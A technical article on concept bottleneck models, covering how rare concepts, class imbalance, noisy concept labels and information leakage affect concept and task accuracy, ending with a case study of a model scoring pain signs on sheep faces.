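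**Collecting more positives** is the only remedy here that adds information about what the concept looks like. It takes a lot of searching, since at 0.5% prevalence a random search turns up one positive per 200 images. *Mind the Tail* (2026) describes a less laborious alternative: choosing training images from a larger pool so that more concepts are well represented. Compared with random selection, this improved recognition most on test images containing the concepts whose representation had increased. The result is indirect evidence about concept detection, because it measures recognition accuracy on those images. Enriching the training set also raises the detector's scores, much as weighting does, so the scores need the same correction when the detector is used where the concept occurs at its natural rate.

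Tsoumplekas and colleagues removed every concept with fewer than 750 training examples, which left six. Koh and colleagues had likewise dropped eight rare x-ray signs. The average score improves because the hardest concepts are gone, but the model can no longer report them. If a knee x-ray shows a cyst, the explanation omits it, just as it would if the model had a cyst detector that never fired. Dropping the concept at least lets the user see from the model's list of concepts that it is missing.

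Studies of rare classes give some idea of how much these methods can help. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) tested three cell-type identification models on three datasets. With unweighted cross-entropy, accuracy was higher than mean F1, which was higher than rare-class recall, in all nine model-dataset pairs. Reweighting helped most on a dataset whose largest class was 603 times the size of its smallest. It helped less on one with a ratio of 2,822, so the degree of imbalance alone does not predict the benefit.

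Oversampling can also leave room to improve rare-class recall. *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning* (2026) reports tests on image-and-text models trained on oversampled rare classes. Describing the classes in different words at test time raised rare-class recall by a further 0.9 to 9.5 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset, but generally reduced recall somewhat on frequent classes.

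### Why balanced classes can leave concepts unbalanced

Many of these methods balance the final labels, which need not help the concepts. A concept's prevalence is an average over classes:

```
P(concept) = sum over classes of  P(class) × P(concept | class)
```

Balancing the classes changes each class's share of the data, but not how often a concept occurs within a class. Suppose cysts occur in 4% of the x-rays with the most severe of four grades and in no others, and that this grade makes up 10% of the data. Cysts then appear in 0.4% of all x-rays. With equal numbers of each grade, they would appear in 1%, which is still rare. The bird dataset already has similar numbers of photographs per species, yet some of its attributes are rare.

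Weighting the label loss can leave the concept detectors unchanged. In their email experiment, Bogani and colleagues fitted the label predictor on 185 legitimate and 366 phishing emails, and weighted the two classes to compensate for the imbalance. They had trained the six concept detectors separately, so this weighting had no effect on any concept score.

In *Coverage-Aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts*, Ahammed, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied how often each concept occurs within each class, which they call coverage. In CelebA, with blond hair as the label and the other 39 attributes as concepts, 27% of the class-concept pairs had coverage below 5%. In a set of 413 skin-lesion images, 34% of pairs did. In the bird dataset, with all 312 original attributes, 67% did, but many of those pairs match a species with an attribute it does not have. Resampling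 the classes to equal size left the ranking of pairs by coverage almost unchanged, with correlations above 0.99 on all three datasets. This was expected, because coverage by definition does not depend on class size.

The team then compared the quarter of pairs with the most coverage to the quarter with the least. On CelebA, a model with ordinary concept training had a mean F1 of about 0.87 on the first group and 0.44 on the second. F1 falls as prevalence falls, so there would be some gap even if the detectors were equally good.

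SemCovNet compensates for rare concept-class pairs by combining what the model has learned about a concept in one class with what it has learned from other classes and concepts. The fewer examples a pair has, the more the model relies on the other classes and concepts. In a controlled comparison on CelebA, adding this mechanism raised F1 on the low-coverage pairs by 0.022.

On the skin lesions, F1 for low-coverage pairs rose from 0.562 to 0.573, and the gap to high-coverage pairs shrank from 0.090 to 0.055. F1 for high-coverage pairs must therefore have fallen from 0.652 to 0.628, and this drop accounts for about two-thirds of the narrowing.

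Ahammed and colleagues also ran the most direct test of reweighting. They picked 24 bird-attribute pairs and removed some, all, or none of the training evidence for each, while leaving the same attribute unchanged for other species. They then measured how well a simple classifier could read the attribute from the trained network.

| Method | F1 with all the evidence | F1 with none |
|---|---|---|
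| Ordinary concept training | 0.675 | 0.665 |
| Extra weight on low-coverage pairs | 0.650 | 0.661 |
| Training on the worst-performing groups | 0.655 | 0.660 |
| SemCovNet | 0.679 | 0.682 |

Neither reweighting nor focusing on the worst groups beat ordinary training, though the 95% intervals, roughly 0.04 either way, don't rule out small effects. Ordinary training lost only 0.010 when all the evidence for a pair was missing, so this experiment gives little support to the team's conclusion that reducing coverage harms what a model learns. The loss was probably small because the network could learn the attribute from other species. If so, the total number of positive examples matters more than the number within each class, and a concept that is rare in every class is harder to learn.

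### Wrong labels do more damage to rare concepts

So far we have assumed that the concept labels are correct. Suppose annotators wrongly mark a cyst in 1% of the x-rays that have none. If 100 of 10,000 x-rays show a cyst, that adds 99 false positive labels, so about half of the 199 labelled positives are wrong. For a concept present in half the x-rays, the same error rate makes only about 1% of the labelled positives wrong.

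Weighting then gives each false positive label the same large weight as a true one. If the test labels contain the same kind of errors, even a perfect detector will find only 100 of the 199 labelled cysts, so its measured recall will be about 50%.

Concepts that annotators miss cause a different kind of harm. If annotators overlook half of all cysts, even an unmistakable cyst is labeled positive only half the time, so the best unweighted score for it never rises above 0.5.

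Park and colleagues made the most systematic study of such errors. They flipped each concept label in the training data with a fixed probability of up to 40%, in the bird dataset and the AwA2 animal photographs. They also changed class labels at the same rates and found that concept errors alone did almost as much damage as both kinds together. Their main experiments used independent training, repeated with three random seeds.

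With correct labels, the bird model had a concept accuracy of 96.5% and named 74.3% of the species correctly. The next table gives the results for 10% and 40% noise under all three training schemes.

| Dataset and training | Concept accuracy, 10% noise | Concept accuracy, 40% noise | Task accuracy, 10% noise | Task accuracy, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, independent | 93.8% | 85.4% | 57.7% | 4.0% |
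| Birds, sequential | 93.8% | 85.4% | 66.6% | 6.1% |
| Birds, joint | 85.9% | 57.3% | 75.2% | 50.1% |
| AwA2, independent | 78.4% | 75.3% | 85.5% | 41.9% |
| AwA2, sequential | 78.4% | 75.3% | 87.6% | 70.1% |
| AwA2, joint | 74.2% | 57.4% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

The independent bird model had a tolerable concept accuracy of 85.4% but a task accuracy of only 4.0%. Part of the reason is probably that label noise narrows the range of concept scores. If a share γ of the labels is flipped at random, the best unweighted score changes from p to γ + (1 − 2γ)p. The new score is still above 0.5 whenever p is, which protects concept accuracy. But at 40% noise all scores lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so the label predictor has little to distinguish one species from another. Sequential training lets the label predictor adapt to the narrower range, and sequential models did better on AwA2. They failed almost as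 badly on the birds at 40% noise, though, so the narrow range can't be the only cause.

Randomly flipping labels especially harms rare concepts. When 20% of labels are flipped, about 83% of the positive labels for an attribute with 5% prevalence are wrong. At 40%, most bird attributes appear about 2,000 times in the training labels, whether they were originally common or rare. Real annotators are unlikely to see a rare attribute in 40% of the birds that lack it, so the highest noise levels are better treated as a stress test than as a forecast. Errors confined to groups of related attributes, such as wing colours, caused similar damage.

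The errors were very uneven across concepts. About 23% of concepts lost more accuracy than the average, and Park and colleagues called these "susceptible". At 20% noise, accuracy was 66.5% for susceptible concepts and 99.0% for the others. At 40% noise, it was 39.6% and 98.6%. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the label were all susceptible.

The team suspects that the susceptible concepts are more ambiguous, but the noise may instead have mainly lowered recall. The bird labels are class-level, meaning all birds of a species share the same labels, so accuracy within a species on an attribute it has equals the detector's recall. If the susceptible concepts are mostly those present in each bird, 39.6% accuracy means the detector missed about 60% of them, while the many absent attributes kept the average accuracy high.

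Two remedies helped somewhat. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours network weights where small changes have little effect on the loss, raised accuracy on the susceptible concepts by about four percentage points at both noise levels. At 20% noise, correcting the five most uncertain concepts per photograph raised task accuracy from 50.3% to 71.2%, while correcting five random concepts raised it to 56.2%.

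The second method needs well-calibrated scores, which Park and colleagues acknowledge may be unavailable when data are scarce or highly imbalanced. It could also miss rare concepts. If a detector gives every image a score of 0.02 for a concept, the concept appears almost certainly absent, so a user who checks only uncertain concepts will not check it.

Joint training preserved task accuracy best and concept accuracy worst, probably because of leakage. When noise on AwA2 rose from 10% to 40%, the joint model's task accuracy fell by only 2.5 percentage points, while its concept accuracy fell by nearly 17. At 40% noise, it still classified four in five animals correctly, even though more than 40% of its concept predictions were wrong.

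## Why the final label can be right when a concept is wrong

Leakage probably explains how Park and colleagues' joint model kept classifying animals correctly despite its poor concept predictions. But a label can also be right despite a wrong concept for more ordinary reasons. The concept may be so rare that it determines few labels, or another concept may provide the same evidence. In both cases, unlike with leakage, each score can still represent the concept it is named after, so it matters which explanation applies.

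### A rare concept decides few labels

Take a CBM with hard concepts. Keep its label predictor and all its other concept values fixed, and replace a perfect detector for concept j with one that never fires. Where the concept is absent, both detectors output 0, so the label predictor receives the same values and gives the same label. The labels can therefore differ only where the concept is present, which limits the change in task accuracy to the concept's prevalence:

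```
|change in task accuracy|  ≤  P(label changes)  ≤  P(concept j present)  =  π_j
```

The loss in task accuracy is often smaller than the share of images that show the concept. Suppose 100 of 10,000 x-rays show a bone cyst and the detector never reports one. Task accuracy can fall by at most one percentage point. If the label would be right with the cyst reported and wrong without it in 60 of those x-rays, and the same either way in the other 40, accuracy falls by 0.6 points. Chance variation can be almost as large. An accuracy of about 80%, measured on the 5,794 test photographs in the bird dataset, has a standard error of 0.5 points.

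Those 60 patients may be the ones who matter most. Suppose the model labels each x-ray "refer" or "routine", and "refer" is correct only for x-rays with both a cyst and a narrowed joint, which are exactly these 60. Without a working cyst detector, the model never outputs "refer". Recall for that class falls from 100% to zero, but task accuracy falls by only 0.6 points. A developer who computed recall for each class would notice this. If the 60 errors were instead spread evenly over four equally common severity grades, recall for each grade would fall by only 0.6 points and would look normal too.

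The same reasoning applies to any hard detector. Replacing a perfect detector with it can change the final label only where it gets the concept wrong, so task accuracy can fall by no more than its error rate. The detector that finds 90 cysts and raises 495 false alarms is wrong on 505 x-rays and could lower task accuracy by up to 5.05 points, compared with at most one point for the detector that never fires. Task accuracy, like pooled concept accuracy, can be higher with the detector that never fires, even though it finds no cysts.

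The bound extends to several concepts if their detectors are switched off one at a time. Each step changes task accuracy by at most that concept's prevalence, so the total change is at most the sum of the prevalences. A model that misses every occurrence of five concepts, each with a prevalence of 1%, loses at most five percentage points of accuracy. As the concepts become more common, this bound soon becomes too loose to be useful. For ten attributes that each appear in 5% of bird photographs, it allows a loss of 50 points. But if all ten attributes belong to the same ten species, only 5% of photographs contain any of them, and the loss cannot exceed five points.

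The bound does not always hold for soft scores. Soft scores also vary among inputs that lack the concept, so replacing a soft detector can change the labels of those inputs too.

### Another concept can carry the same evidence

The detector for a common concept can also fail with little effect on the label if a second concept occurs in nearly the same inputs. Suppose a label predictor adds one point for a narrowed joint and one for a bone spur, and reports severe arthritis if the total is at least 1. The last column gives the total when the spur detector never detects a spur.

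| Narrowed joint | Bone spur | X-rays | Correct total | Total with spurs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| No | No | 5,800 | 0 | 0 |

The model misses all 4,100 spurs, but the label changes in only the 100 x-rays where a spur appears alone. Task accuracy therefore falls by at most one percentage point, although the prevalence bound allows a drop of up to 41.

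The label predictor determines how much protection redundancy gives. If severe arthritis required a total of 2, missing the spurs would change 4,000 labels. Sequential training could correct most of these errors, because a label predictor trained on the faulty detector's output would get no useful information from spurs and would give narrowing a weight of 2. It would then be wrong only on the 100 x-rays with narrowing alone. Its labels would be nearly as accurate as before, but its explanations would never include spurs.

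Sometimes the redundancy runs in one direction. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of "black", which entails "dark colour". If the model detects "black", the label predictor can make up for a missed "dark colour", but a dark bird need not be black. The bird dataset has plenty of room for such overlap because it uses 112 attributes for 200 species, while eight yes-or-no attributes could in principle tell 256 species apart.

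Redundancy differs from a reasoning shortcut, in which the concepts are systematically mistaken but still give the right labels. Here the narrowing score is correct and is good evidence for the label. But the overlap between spurs and narrowing may not hold at another hospital. If spurs without narrowing made up 10% of the x-rays there, the same model would lose up to ten percentage points of accuracy, even though neither detector had changed.

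### Scores can carry the label

Leakage is different because it gives the label predictor information that the named concepts do not contain. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier of cats and dogs whose only concepts are "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, so the true concepts cannot distinguish them. But the concept detector can score fur slightly higher than tail for cats and the reverse for dogs, which lets the label predictor tell them apart.

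With invented numbers, the code might look like this:

| Image | Fur score | Tail score | 100 × (fur − tail) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.95 | 0.90 | +5 | Cat |
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.95 | −5 | Dog |

At a threshold of 0.5, every concept prediction is correct. A sigmoid turns the totals into probabilities of 99.3% for the right animal, which cuts the label loss from 0.69, the loss for a coin toss, to less than 0.01. Lowering one concept score from 0.95 to 0.90 adds only 0.05 to the concept loss, so the change would reduce the total loss in joint training even with a λ of 10.

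If a user corrects the dog's fur score to its true value of 1, the total becomes 100 × (1 − 0.95) = +5, and the label changes to "cat". If the user also sets tail to 1, the total is 0, which favors neither label, because the corrections have removed the difference between the scores that encoded the label.

Such a code needs a detector whose scores differ between the classes and a label predictor that has learned to use that difference. Joint training can produce both. Sequential training does not train the detector to create these differences, but the label predictor can learn to use any that arise by accident. Independent training fits the label predictor to true concept values, so the predictor cannot learn a code from the detector's scores.

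A model can encode extra information about the label in a rare concept's score with little increase in the concept loss. For example, raising a cyst score from 0.001 to 0.01 on an x-ray without a cyst adds about 0.009 to the concept loss, and the hard prediction stays "absent". But the logit rises by 2.3, which is easily enough for a label predictor that takes logits as input to use. The concept can therefore affect the predicted label even if the model never predicts that it is present.

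### How researchers found it

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu and colleagues, 2021) showed that the concept scores of CBMs can contain more information than the concepts do. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) reports that Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training and suggested training the detector without the label.

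Mahinpei and colleagues then showed that this is not enough. They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test data of a handwritten digit dataset, then trained a detector for the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The label was whether the digit was odd or even. Both concepts were absent from every image, so with equal numbers of odd and even digits, a label predictor given the true concepts could do no better than 50% accuracy, but one trained on the detector's soft scores reached 69%.

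A soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent", and this distance varies even when all the images are on the same side. Here the distances roughly preserved the main direction of variation among the digits, and position along that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy. This is also an extreme case of a rare concept. Because the concept's prevalence is zero, a detector that always answers "absent" is 100% accurate, and its scores can still help predict the label.

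In a second experiment, the team generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts and labeled an example positive if at least two were present. They then jointly trained a CBM on only two of the concepts. Predicting the label from the true values of those two concepts alone gives an AUC of at most 0.875, but the CBM reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding an unnamed third score to hold the missing information did not reliably help, because in some runs that score did not align with the missing concept.

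Havasi and colleagues measured this downside on the bird photographs. They define concept accuracy strictly, as the share of photographs for which the model gets all 112 attributes right.

| Bird model | All attributes right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
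| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

Lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 hardly changed label accuracy, but only about one photograph in a thousand then had a fully correct concept list. That fraction does not measure how many errors the other lists contained.

The team argues that a model this inaccurate on concepts can predict labels well only through leakage, but redundancy could in principle produce the same combination of accuracies. The intervention results are better evidence of leakage. The sequential and joint soft models became less accurate as the team supplied true concept values, and they still made mistakes when given all of them. If redundancy were the whole explanation, the true values should have improved accuracy or left it unchanged.

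The last row of the table shows that leakage was hardly necessary here. An autoregressive detector predicts each concept from the image and the concepts it has already predicted, so it can represent that fur and scales exclude each other. With this detector, the hard model came within one percentage point of the best soft model. This worked because the 112 attributes contain all the information in the photograph about the species label.

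### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose two scores based on mutual information. The mutual information I(a; b) is the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and it is zero if the two are independent. With c for true concept values, ĉ for predicted ones and y for the label, the scores are in outline:

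```
concepts-task leakage (CTL)  =  average over concepts of
                                I(ĉ_i ; y) − I(c_i ; y)

interconcept leakage (ICL)   =  average over pairs of concepts of
                                I(ĉ_i ; ĉ_j) − I(c_i ; c_j)
```

In the cat-and-dog example, the true value of "fur" is always 1, so it carries no information about the label. The predicted score is 0.95 for every cat and 0.90 for every dog, so it determines the label. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, that is one bit of information, so CTL is one bit. ICL is also one bit, because either score determines the other.

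Subtracting the true concept's information matters because a good concept should carry some information about the label. Its prevalence limits how much. If cysts are present in 1% of inputs, the true value of that concept carries at most 0.08 bits about anything, so any information beyond that in a cyst score about the label must be leakage.

Parisini and colleagues report that the scores predict how models respond to interventions better than earlier measures do. They trace leakage to several causes, including a missing concept, too little weight on the concept loss, a label predictor of the wrong form, and concept representations that can hold too much information. CEMs, which use a vector for each concept, showed both kinds of leakage. In the team's medical example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none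 of the biopsy concepts records. If the model encodes spread in its score for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade will also unknowingly change the model's information about spread.

A low leakage score does not rule out leakage. If a detector makes many mistakes, its output loses some of the information that the true concept has about the label, and this loss can cancel out leaked information in the subtraction. Averaging across concepts can also hide one badly leaking concept among many clean ones.

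The scores also don't cover information that bypasses the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports them for four models, with a single training run each. An ordinary CBM had a CTL of 0.052 and a CEM 0.098, while the energy-based model (ECBM) had only 0.002. The ECBM did so well because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concept scores carry almost no extra information about the label.

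### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that leakage follows from the training objective. The concept loss rewards a score for containing enough information to predict its concept but does not penalise it for containing other information. In the worst case, a single real-valued score could encode the whole image and still predict its concept perfectly.

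One remedy is to add a penalty that pulls the score for a yes-or-no concept towards +3 whenever the concept is present and towards −3 whenever it is absent. All cats and dogs have fur, so they would all have the same target for "fur". The model also adds random noise to the scores, which makes it harder to encode other information in small differences between them.

The team deliberately left some relevant properties out of the concept list and compared an ordinary CBM with a model under the strictest penalty.

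| Dataset | Concept accuracy, CBM | Concept accuracy, strict | Task accuracy, CBM | Task accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (object shapes) | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 84.8% | 84.8% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 96.3% | 95.8% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 98.1% | 97.6% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In MPI3D, the label was the shape of an object, and the concepts contained little information about that shape. The CBM still identified it almost every time. Both models had perfect concept accuracy, so concept accuracy could not detect the information that accounted for 75 points of task accuracy.

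The losses on the other datasets were smaller, at two to four points. Part of the loss on birds and animals may come from slightly worse concept predictions. On CIFAR-10 the penalty barely reduced leakage. The team estimates that the CBM's scores removed 18.5% of the uncertainty about the omitted properties, and the strict model's scores removed 17.6%. So the argument about the objective holds in general, but how much a model leaks in practice depends heavily on what the concepts leave out. Almudévar and colleagues regard the lower task accuracy as a good sign, since it means the model relies less on information it does not display.

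### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga objects that this standard makes concept-based models impractical, because a list of concepts is rarely complete. If a model has to identify reptiles and nobody has labelled "scales", even perfect values for the other concepts may not be enough. The choice is then between an inaccurate model and one that uses evidence outside the labelled concepts.

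One experiment used only 22 of the bird task's 112 attributes. An independent CBM predicted the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A hybrid model, which passes 500 unnamed values to the label predictor alongside the 22 concept scores, reached 73.3%. Their average concept AUC was almost the same, at 93.9% and 93.7%.

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let r be the unnamed part of what the label predictor receives, and let c̄_i be the part that a user replaces when correcting concept i:

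```
sufficiency     I(y ; r | c)  ≈  I(y ; x | c)

localisation    I(y ; c̄_i | everything else the label predictor receives)
                ≈  I(y ; c_i | the other true concepts)
```

Sufficiency means that r contains all the information the image x carries about the label beyond the true concepts. Localisation means that each concept's own contribution stays in the part a user can correct. The cat-and-dog code fails sufficiency because that model has no unnamed part. Everything the image adds about the label is therefore in the scores that a correction overwrites.

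Correcting a hybrid model's concepts often has little effect on its prediction, because the unnamed values already provide enough information to predict the label. To address this, Espinosa Zarlenga added a term to the training loss, which is the label loss after every predicted concept is replaced with its true value. The hybrid model then improved steadily as he corrected more concepts. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species were also among the independent CBM's five largest. Two independent CBMs from different training runs shared 4.5, while a hybrid without the extra term shared only 2.0 with the independent model.

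The weight comparison shows that the named concepts have the largest individual weights, but not that they contribute most to the prediction, since 500 small weights can together have more effect than five large ones. The hybrid's extra 26 points of accuracy must come mostly from the unnamed values, because its concept scores are no better than the independent model's.

The dispute is partly about what counts as "leakage". When concepts are missing, Havasi and colleagues also add unnamed values in a separate side channel, and they present this as a way to avoid leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga counts the same kind of channel as leakage. Both want accurate named concepts that users can correct, with the remaining information stored elsewhere.

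They differ more over what an explanation should do. He argues that if the concept list is incomplete, no concept-based model can fully explain its labels, whether or not it leaks. This seems wrong for a hard CBM. Its label predictor receives only the concept list, so even if the list describes the bird poorly, a user can trace each mistake to a wrong concept or a bad rule. In the hybrid, a user can see all 22 concepts and still not know why the model chose the label. That may be acceptable in exchange for 26 points of accuracy, if the user knows about it.

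### Telling harmless leakage from harmful

Sufficiency and localisation do not guarantee that corrections are harmless. Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting the concepts can increase the expected label loss by an arbitrarily large amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as desired. The label predictor may have learned to use the unnamed values in combination with the *predicted* concepts, including their errors. Correcting a concept while the unnamed values stay fixed then creates a combination on which it predicts poorly. Espinosa Zarlenga had warned that no property of the concept representations alone can guarantee useful corrections, because the result also depends on the label predictor. The proof therefore undermines the two conditions as a definition of "benign" more than it does his practical proposal.

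To test the proposal, Verghese and colleagues built 80 different sets of 50 bird attributes, trained hybrid models on each, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With the extra loss term, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the label loss on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than with no corrections.

The increases were small, with the largest in each model averaging 0.005, and an order counts as harmful if it raises the average loss at all. A second loss term, which penalises each correction that makes the label worse, lowered the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average largest increase to 0.0004. Task accuracy was about 78% with both terms, one, or neither, so it could not have shown which model was safest to correct.

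Tests of this kind should therefore correct a few concepts at a time, in orders that users would plausibly choose. They should also count how many right labels become wrong. The average loss can fall because predictions improve slightly on most images, even if correcting a rare concept makes some right labels wrong.

It also helps to know how much of the label depends on unnamed information. Havasi and colleagues define a completeness score for this:

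```
completeness  =  I(y ; c) / I(y ; c, x)
```

A score of 1 means that, once the true concepts are known, the image adds no information about the label. A score of 0.6 means that the concepts account for 60% of the available information. The side-channel model can also make predictions without using the image's unnamed values, so a developer can measure how much accuracy the channel adds and tell users.

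None of these measurements identifies the unnamed information. It could be a reptile's scales or the background of the photograph. To find out, a developer has to change one while keeping the other fixed, or test the model on photographs where the two no longer occur together.

Corrections can also be less effective on unfamiliar images. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) describes a trade-off between using unnamed information and benefiting from corrections on such images. An ordinary CBM replaces each corrected score with a fixed value, so after enough corrections the label predictor receives values like those it was trained on, even for a strange image. The paper found that accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images then converged. A model that keeps passing on unnamed information lacks this protection, because the unfamiliar part of the image still reaches the label predictor after the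 user has corrected every concept. For example, if the unnamed values in an x-ray model encode which scanner took the picture, its labels and corrections may both seem reliable until the hospital buys a new scanner.

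## Rare pain signs in sheep and other clinical data

Sheep in pain show facial changes that a trained observer can score. The ears rotate or flip, the eyes partly close, and the muzzle tightens from a shallow U into a V. Most sheep show none of these signs at any given time, so a model that predicts them has to learn these concepts from few examples. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán trained such a model and published results for each concept, so readers can check their interpretation against those results.

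### Eight facial states and three pain levels

The dataset has 484 photographs, of which 334 show sheep with no pain, 126 with moderate pain and 24 with severe pain. It also labels 1,941 facial regions (eyes, ears and noses) with one of eight states each from the Sheep Pain Facial Expression Scale, a clinical scoring system. Each state has a pain level of 0, 1 or 2, and a photograph's label is the highest level among its regions, so one flipped ear makes a photograph "severe". The true states, which serve as the concepts, therefore fully determine the true label.

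The model is a CBM. An image network encodes each region, mixes in information from the other regions of the same face, and compares the result with fixed numerical representations of phrases such as "ears rotated backward". Each region's scores for its possible states add up to 1. For each state, the model keeps the highest score anywhere on the face. A linear label predictor receives only these eight scores. The concept and label predictors are trained jointly, with λ = 1.

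The team used five-fold cross-validation. They split the photographs into five parts and trained five models, each tested on a different part. For each model, they used another part to select the best version, which left about 290 photographs for training.

Always answering "no pain" would be right for 69% of the photographs, so the main task measure is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

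```
κ = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Chance agreement is the expected accuracy if the model's answers were randomly shuffled among the photographs. For a model that always answers "no pain", accuracy and chance agreement are both 0.69, so κ is 0. A perfect model has a κ of 1. The CBM had an accuracy of 0.804 and a κ of 0.524, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.59.

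Kappa can still be high when a model fails on the rarest class. A model that called all 24 severe cases "moderate" but labelled the rest of the photographs correctly would have a κ of 0.89.

A black-box model that averaged the encoded regions did somewhat better than the CBM, with a κ of 0.609. The team's first attempt at an explainable model reached 0.578. It used written descriptions of pain signs, but image features could also influence the label directly. Its attention maps looked sensible, yet removing a description changed the predicted label's logit by only about 0.0001. The team then built the bottleneck so that the label would have to depend on the named states.

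### Training without concept labels

That dependence does not guarantee that the names are right. The team retrained the CBM without concept labels and also varied how many times regions exchange information.

| Version | Kappa | Task accuracy | Pooled concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CBM (one exchange) | 0.524 | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| No concept labels | 0.528 | 79.1% | 10.9% |
| No exchange between regions | 0.446 | 77.7% | 91.1% |
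| Three exchanges | 0.412 | 77.1% | 91.3% |

Without concept labels, κ hardly changed, but concept accuracy fell sharply. The standard deviation of κ across folds was about 0.1 for this version, so the result does not prove that the two models predict pain equally well. Still, a developer who saw only the task results would not have noticed the drop in concept accuracy.

An accuracy of 10.9% is far worse than the 40% or so expected from picking a random state for each region. The model classified only about 212 regions correctly, so it got at most about one in eight of the 1,687 normal (level-0) regions right. It may have been doing something close to labelling every ear as rotated, every eye as partly closed and every nose as a shallow V, which would score 11.3%.

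A model can predict the label correctly even when its concept scores don't match their names. If the "ear rotated" score is high for relaxed ears, the label predictor can learn to treat a high score as evidence of no pain. The fixed text representations did not prevent this, because the image network could still match relaxed ears to any phrase. Testing whether changing the concept scores changes the label would not have revealed the mismatch either, because the label depends on those scores whatever they measure.

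### Recounting the results by region

The full CBM's pooled concept accuracy of 0.801 is below the majority baseline of 0.869, which comes from always giving each region its most common state. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán argue that this comparison is unfair to the model. In their reading, it gives up a little accuracy on common states to find the rare ones that indicate pain. They cite its balanced recall of 0.563, against 0.429 for the majority baseline, and the results for each state:

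| State | Pain level | Regions | Share of region type | Recall | Recall ÷ share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear flat | 0 | 762 | 87.0% | 97.5% | 1.1 |
| Ear rotated | 1 | 80 | 9.1% | 52.5% | 5.8 |
| Ear flipped | 2 | 34 | 3.9% | 32.4% | 8.3 |
| Eye open | 0 | 629 | 85.8% | 97.5% | 1.1 |
| Eye partly closed | 1 | 104 | 14.2% | 58.7% | 4.1 |
| Nose shallow U | 0 | 296 | 89.2% | 24.3% | 0.3 |
| Nose shallow V | 1 | 35 | 10.5% | 37.1% | 3.5 |
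| Nose extended V | 2 | 1 | 0.3% | 0% | 0 |

Multiplying each recall by the number of regions gives the number of correct predictions, which can then be added up for each part of the face:

| Part of face | Regions | Correct, model | Correct, majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 876 | 796 (90.9%) | 762 (87.0%) |
| Eyes | 733 | 674 (92.0%) | 629 (85.8%) |
| Nose | 332 | 85 (25.6%) | 296 (89.2%) |
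| All | 1,941 | 1,555 (80.1%) | 1,687 (86.9%) |

On both ears and eyes, the model finds rare states and is more accurate than the baseline, so the proposed trade-off does not appear. It misclassifies 19 flat ears that the baseline gets right, but correctly classifies 53 rotated or flipped ears that the baseline gets wrong. For eyes, the corresponding numbers are 16 and 61.

The entire shortfall comes from the nose, where the model is right 211 fewer times than the baseline. Its balanced recall is also lower there, averaging 0.31 over the two nose states with more than one example, compared with 0.50 for the baseline. The low pooled accuracy therefore reflected a real failure, although it could not show where the failure was. The team's preferred summary, balanced recall over seven states, obscured that failure by averaging the nose results with good results on the ears and eyes.

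The last column of the per-state table can also mislead, because it divides recall by a state's share and ignores false alarms. A detector that called every ear "flipped" would score 26, about three times the model's 8.3. By this measure, the model appears to detect the shallow V on the nose (3.5) nearly as well as the partly closed eye (4.1).

Precision is a better check, and it can be partly calculated from the published recalls. Eyes have only two states, so the model must have labeled all 16 misclassified open eyes "partly closed". With 61 correct detections, the precision for that label is 61/77, or 79%. When the model reports a rotated or flipped ear, the ear is abnormal in at least 53 of every 72 cases (74%), although the model may have confused the two states. These results are respectable for signs that appear in about one region in seven.

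### The sign that occurs once

The extended V is the most severe nose state, and only one nose in the dataset has it. The model nevertheless predicted it for six of the eleven noses in the first twelve test photographs. The annotations list all six as a relaxed, shallow U, and the model labelled the photographs of all six "no pain".

The label predictor used this supposed sign of severe pain as evidence that the sheep was *not* in pain. It gave the extended V a weight of +0.619 towards "no pain", the largest positive weight for any combination of state and pain level. In one example, the explanation lists a "strongly tense sheep muzzle", but the predicted label is "no pain", which is correct. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán call this leakage. The score seems to track some visual feature of pain-free sheep rather than the concept it is named after.

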